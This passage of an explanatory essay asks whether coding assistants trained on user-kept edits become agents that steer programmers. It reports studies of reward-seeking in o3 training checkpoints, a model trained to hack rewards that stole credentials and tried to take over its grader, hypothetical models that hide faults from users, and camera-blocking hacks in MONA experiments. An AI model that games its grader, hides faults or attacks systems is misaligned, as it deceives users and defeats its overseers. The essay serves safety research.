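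Models without such training do worse. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that, in a survey experiment on how people judge accuracy, ordinary language models got the direction of several effects right but did not consistently get the size right. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states a further objection in its title. A model might know that 70 percent of programmers keep a certain kind of edit without knowing whether a longer explanation would raise or lower that share.

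Predicting each programmer's preference also has to work better than following a good fixed habit, which is fairly hard. Suppose 60 percent of programmers prefer short explanations and 40 percent prefer long ones, and that programmers keep 80 percent of edits explained the way they prefer and 60 percent of the others. An assistant that always explains briefly gets 72 percent of its edits kept. One that guesses each programmer's preference does better only if it guesses right more than 60 percent of the time. If it guesses right 70 percent of the time, programmers keep 74 percent of its edits.

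Even that advantage may not require planning, because training can teach a model different habits for different cues, as it did when the simulated therapist learned to single out gullible users. Prediction has a clear advantage only when the cues are new or their meaning has changed. That happens often in long tasks for unfamiliar teams, but rarely when a user is accepting or rejecting a one-line suggestion. The premise is therefore more plausible for agents like Composer than for Tab, though no published experiment on deployed metrics has tested it for either.

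### What the system would be aiming at

Even a model that predicts people well might not use its predictions to pursue anything. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that reward is not the optimization target of the systems it trains. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the computations for recognizing trash and grabbing it, none of which has to involve the idea of reward. He also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that aims for reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that don't generally aim for fitness.

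The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, such as those that search at each move for the action with the highest predicted reward. Turner has also revised part of his view, noting that language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen computations that use it. He still expects that ordinary training won't by itself produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

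Turner's argument mainly limits what a coding system would aim at. A system that aimed to get the programmer to keep an edit would be a consequentialist agent even if it gave no weight to the reward its training program calculated.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, have proposed a way to think about such possibilities, which they call the behavioral selection model. A pattern of computation gains influence over a model's behavior to the extent that the behavior it produces leads training to select it. Training acts only on behavior, so quite different motivations can fit the same training record. They come apart in situations like these:

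| What drives the coding model | If the user would miss a fault | If the same fault arises where nothing is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming for working software | Reports it | Reports it |
| Aiming for edits that users keep | Hides it | Hides it |
| Aiming for high reward | Hides it | Has no reason to hide it |
| Habits without an aim | Does what training strengthened in similar cases | Does the same if the cues are the same |

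A model that sought influence later, and wanted high reward now so that its developers would keep using it, would also hide the fault when scored. All of these models could earn the same reward if the training data contains no faults that users miss, but if it contains many, training selects against the honest one because its honesty lowers its reward. The behavioral selection model doesn't predict that training will favor consequentialism, since well-fitted habits can earn just as much reward, but it explains why good behavior in training doesn't show whether a system has become a consequentialist agent.

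Recent experiments give some idea of which motivations arise in practice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested models from several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. They trained two copies of each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described automated graders that reward a certain style of Python code and an authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then measured the gap

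rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate of the style when the authority prefers it

If the first copy uses the style 90 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. As a check, the researchers applied the method to a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

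In the o3 run, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Whether the model kept a promise or broke it to finish a task also came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is good evidence that the behavior depends on a representation of what the grader rewards, because the researchers changed that belief without rewarding either style. But the run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, and a coding style is very different from a plan to influence someone.

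*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of reward hacking, bears more directly on whether a model will switch to new means. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for what real training might do if the company had put little effort into preventing reward hacking. In a simulated cybersecurity test, the trained model attacked the system that supplied its software, stole credentials, moved to other machines, tried to fetch the answer key from an outside company's site and attempted to take over the grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks.

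Trying one route after another toward a high score is much closer to consequentialist agency than habitually writing confident summaries is. But the model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, or no misaligned action that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode (a single attempt at a task), tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research.

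If a coding system generalized in the same way and treated the programmer as its grader, it might try to get a good reaction from the programmer at the end of a three-hour task, but not to keep them subscribed next month. The study used artificial training environments, so it doesn't show whether training on users' reactions would have that effect. But it is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning on outcomes produces only narrow habits.

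### What depends on the answer

If a company stopped all its experiments and training, its product would keep steering people for a while because the last model would still be running. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric that shapes a system during learning from the target states that the system then acts to bring about. After training ends, the metric stops shaping the system, but the system keeps acting. Steering that came from learned habits would fade as programmers noticed it, but the company would have to withdraw a consequentialist model to stop it from steering them.

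Whether the system has learned an aim or only habits also determines how far the steering can spread. Suppose a manager asks the coding assistant whether the team should switch to a rival product, a question that never came up in training. Habits about edits and summaries would have little effect on the answer, though a general habit of pleasing people might. A system that aimed at return visits would have a reason to slant its answer against switching. Because an aim applies wherever the system sees a way to advance it, while a habit is mostly confined to situations that resemble its training, the company's tests would miss this behavior if they covered only programming.

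Finally, the answer affects whether a company should repair the metric or the model. If the model has only learned habits, repairing the metric and retraining should largely work, as when Cursor began to penalize Composer's broken tool calls. A model that pursues reward would also change its behavior, but perhaps only because it had learned what the new metric rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while a grader is watching, so training against misbehavior may leave the underlying preferences unchanged.

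In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says it is fixing or removing environments that reward misaligned behavior and expanding the training meant to make its models aligned. It concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

### Closing the path with a shorter horizon

Another option is to change how training assigns credit, so that it never rewards a long scheme. In *MONA*, which the discussion of myopic recommenders introduced, Farquhar and colleagues combine myopic training with approval from an overseer who looks ahead. Training then favors the action *a* in situation *s* that maximizes

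*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system can still learn to take useful early steps, but only those that the overseer can recognize as useful.

In one MONA experiment, which is close to a coding product, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, although both methods used the same scores for each step. Similarly, a coding agent trained with MONA would gain nothing by asking for vague requirements early so that a programmer would accept more later.

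MONA doesn't prevent influence that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and a confident summary that wins immediate acceptance is another. They also point out that a model may still have long-term aims from elsewhere after the incentive for long schemes is removed. MONA can reduce performance too, because the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

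A good overseer may also be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In data from the original study, ordinary training led to this hack 91.5 percent of the time, and MONA with perfect approval never did. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a program trained to predict good and bad behavior. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the job properly only 11.9 percent of the time, against 99.9 percent with perfect approval. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it isn't strong evidence that learned overseers fail.

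MONA requires that the overseer's approval not depend on actual outcomes. This is the greatest obstacle for a company that wants to train on deployed metrics, because whether an edit survives a day in the codebase is such an outcome. To use MONA, the company would have to reward its model for edits that reviewers *expect* to last, and give up the live data that made deployed metrics attractive.

It could still use A/B tests to choose among the finished models, but those tests would again reward effects on users that unfold over weeks, as the outer loop did in the simulated news service. They would select for those effects very slowly, because each choice among 20 models provides only 4.3 bits of information.
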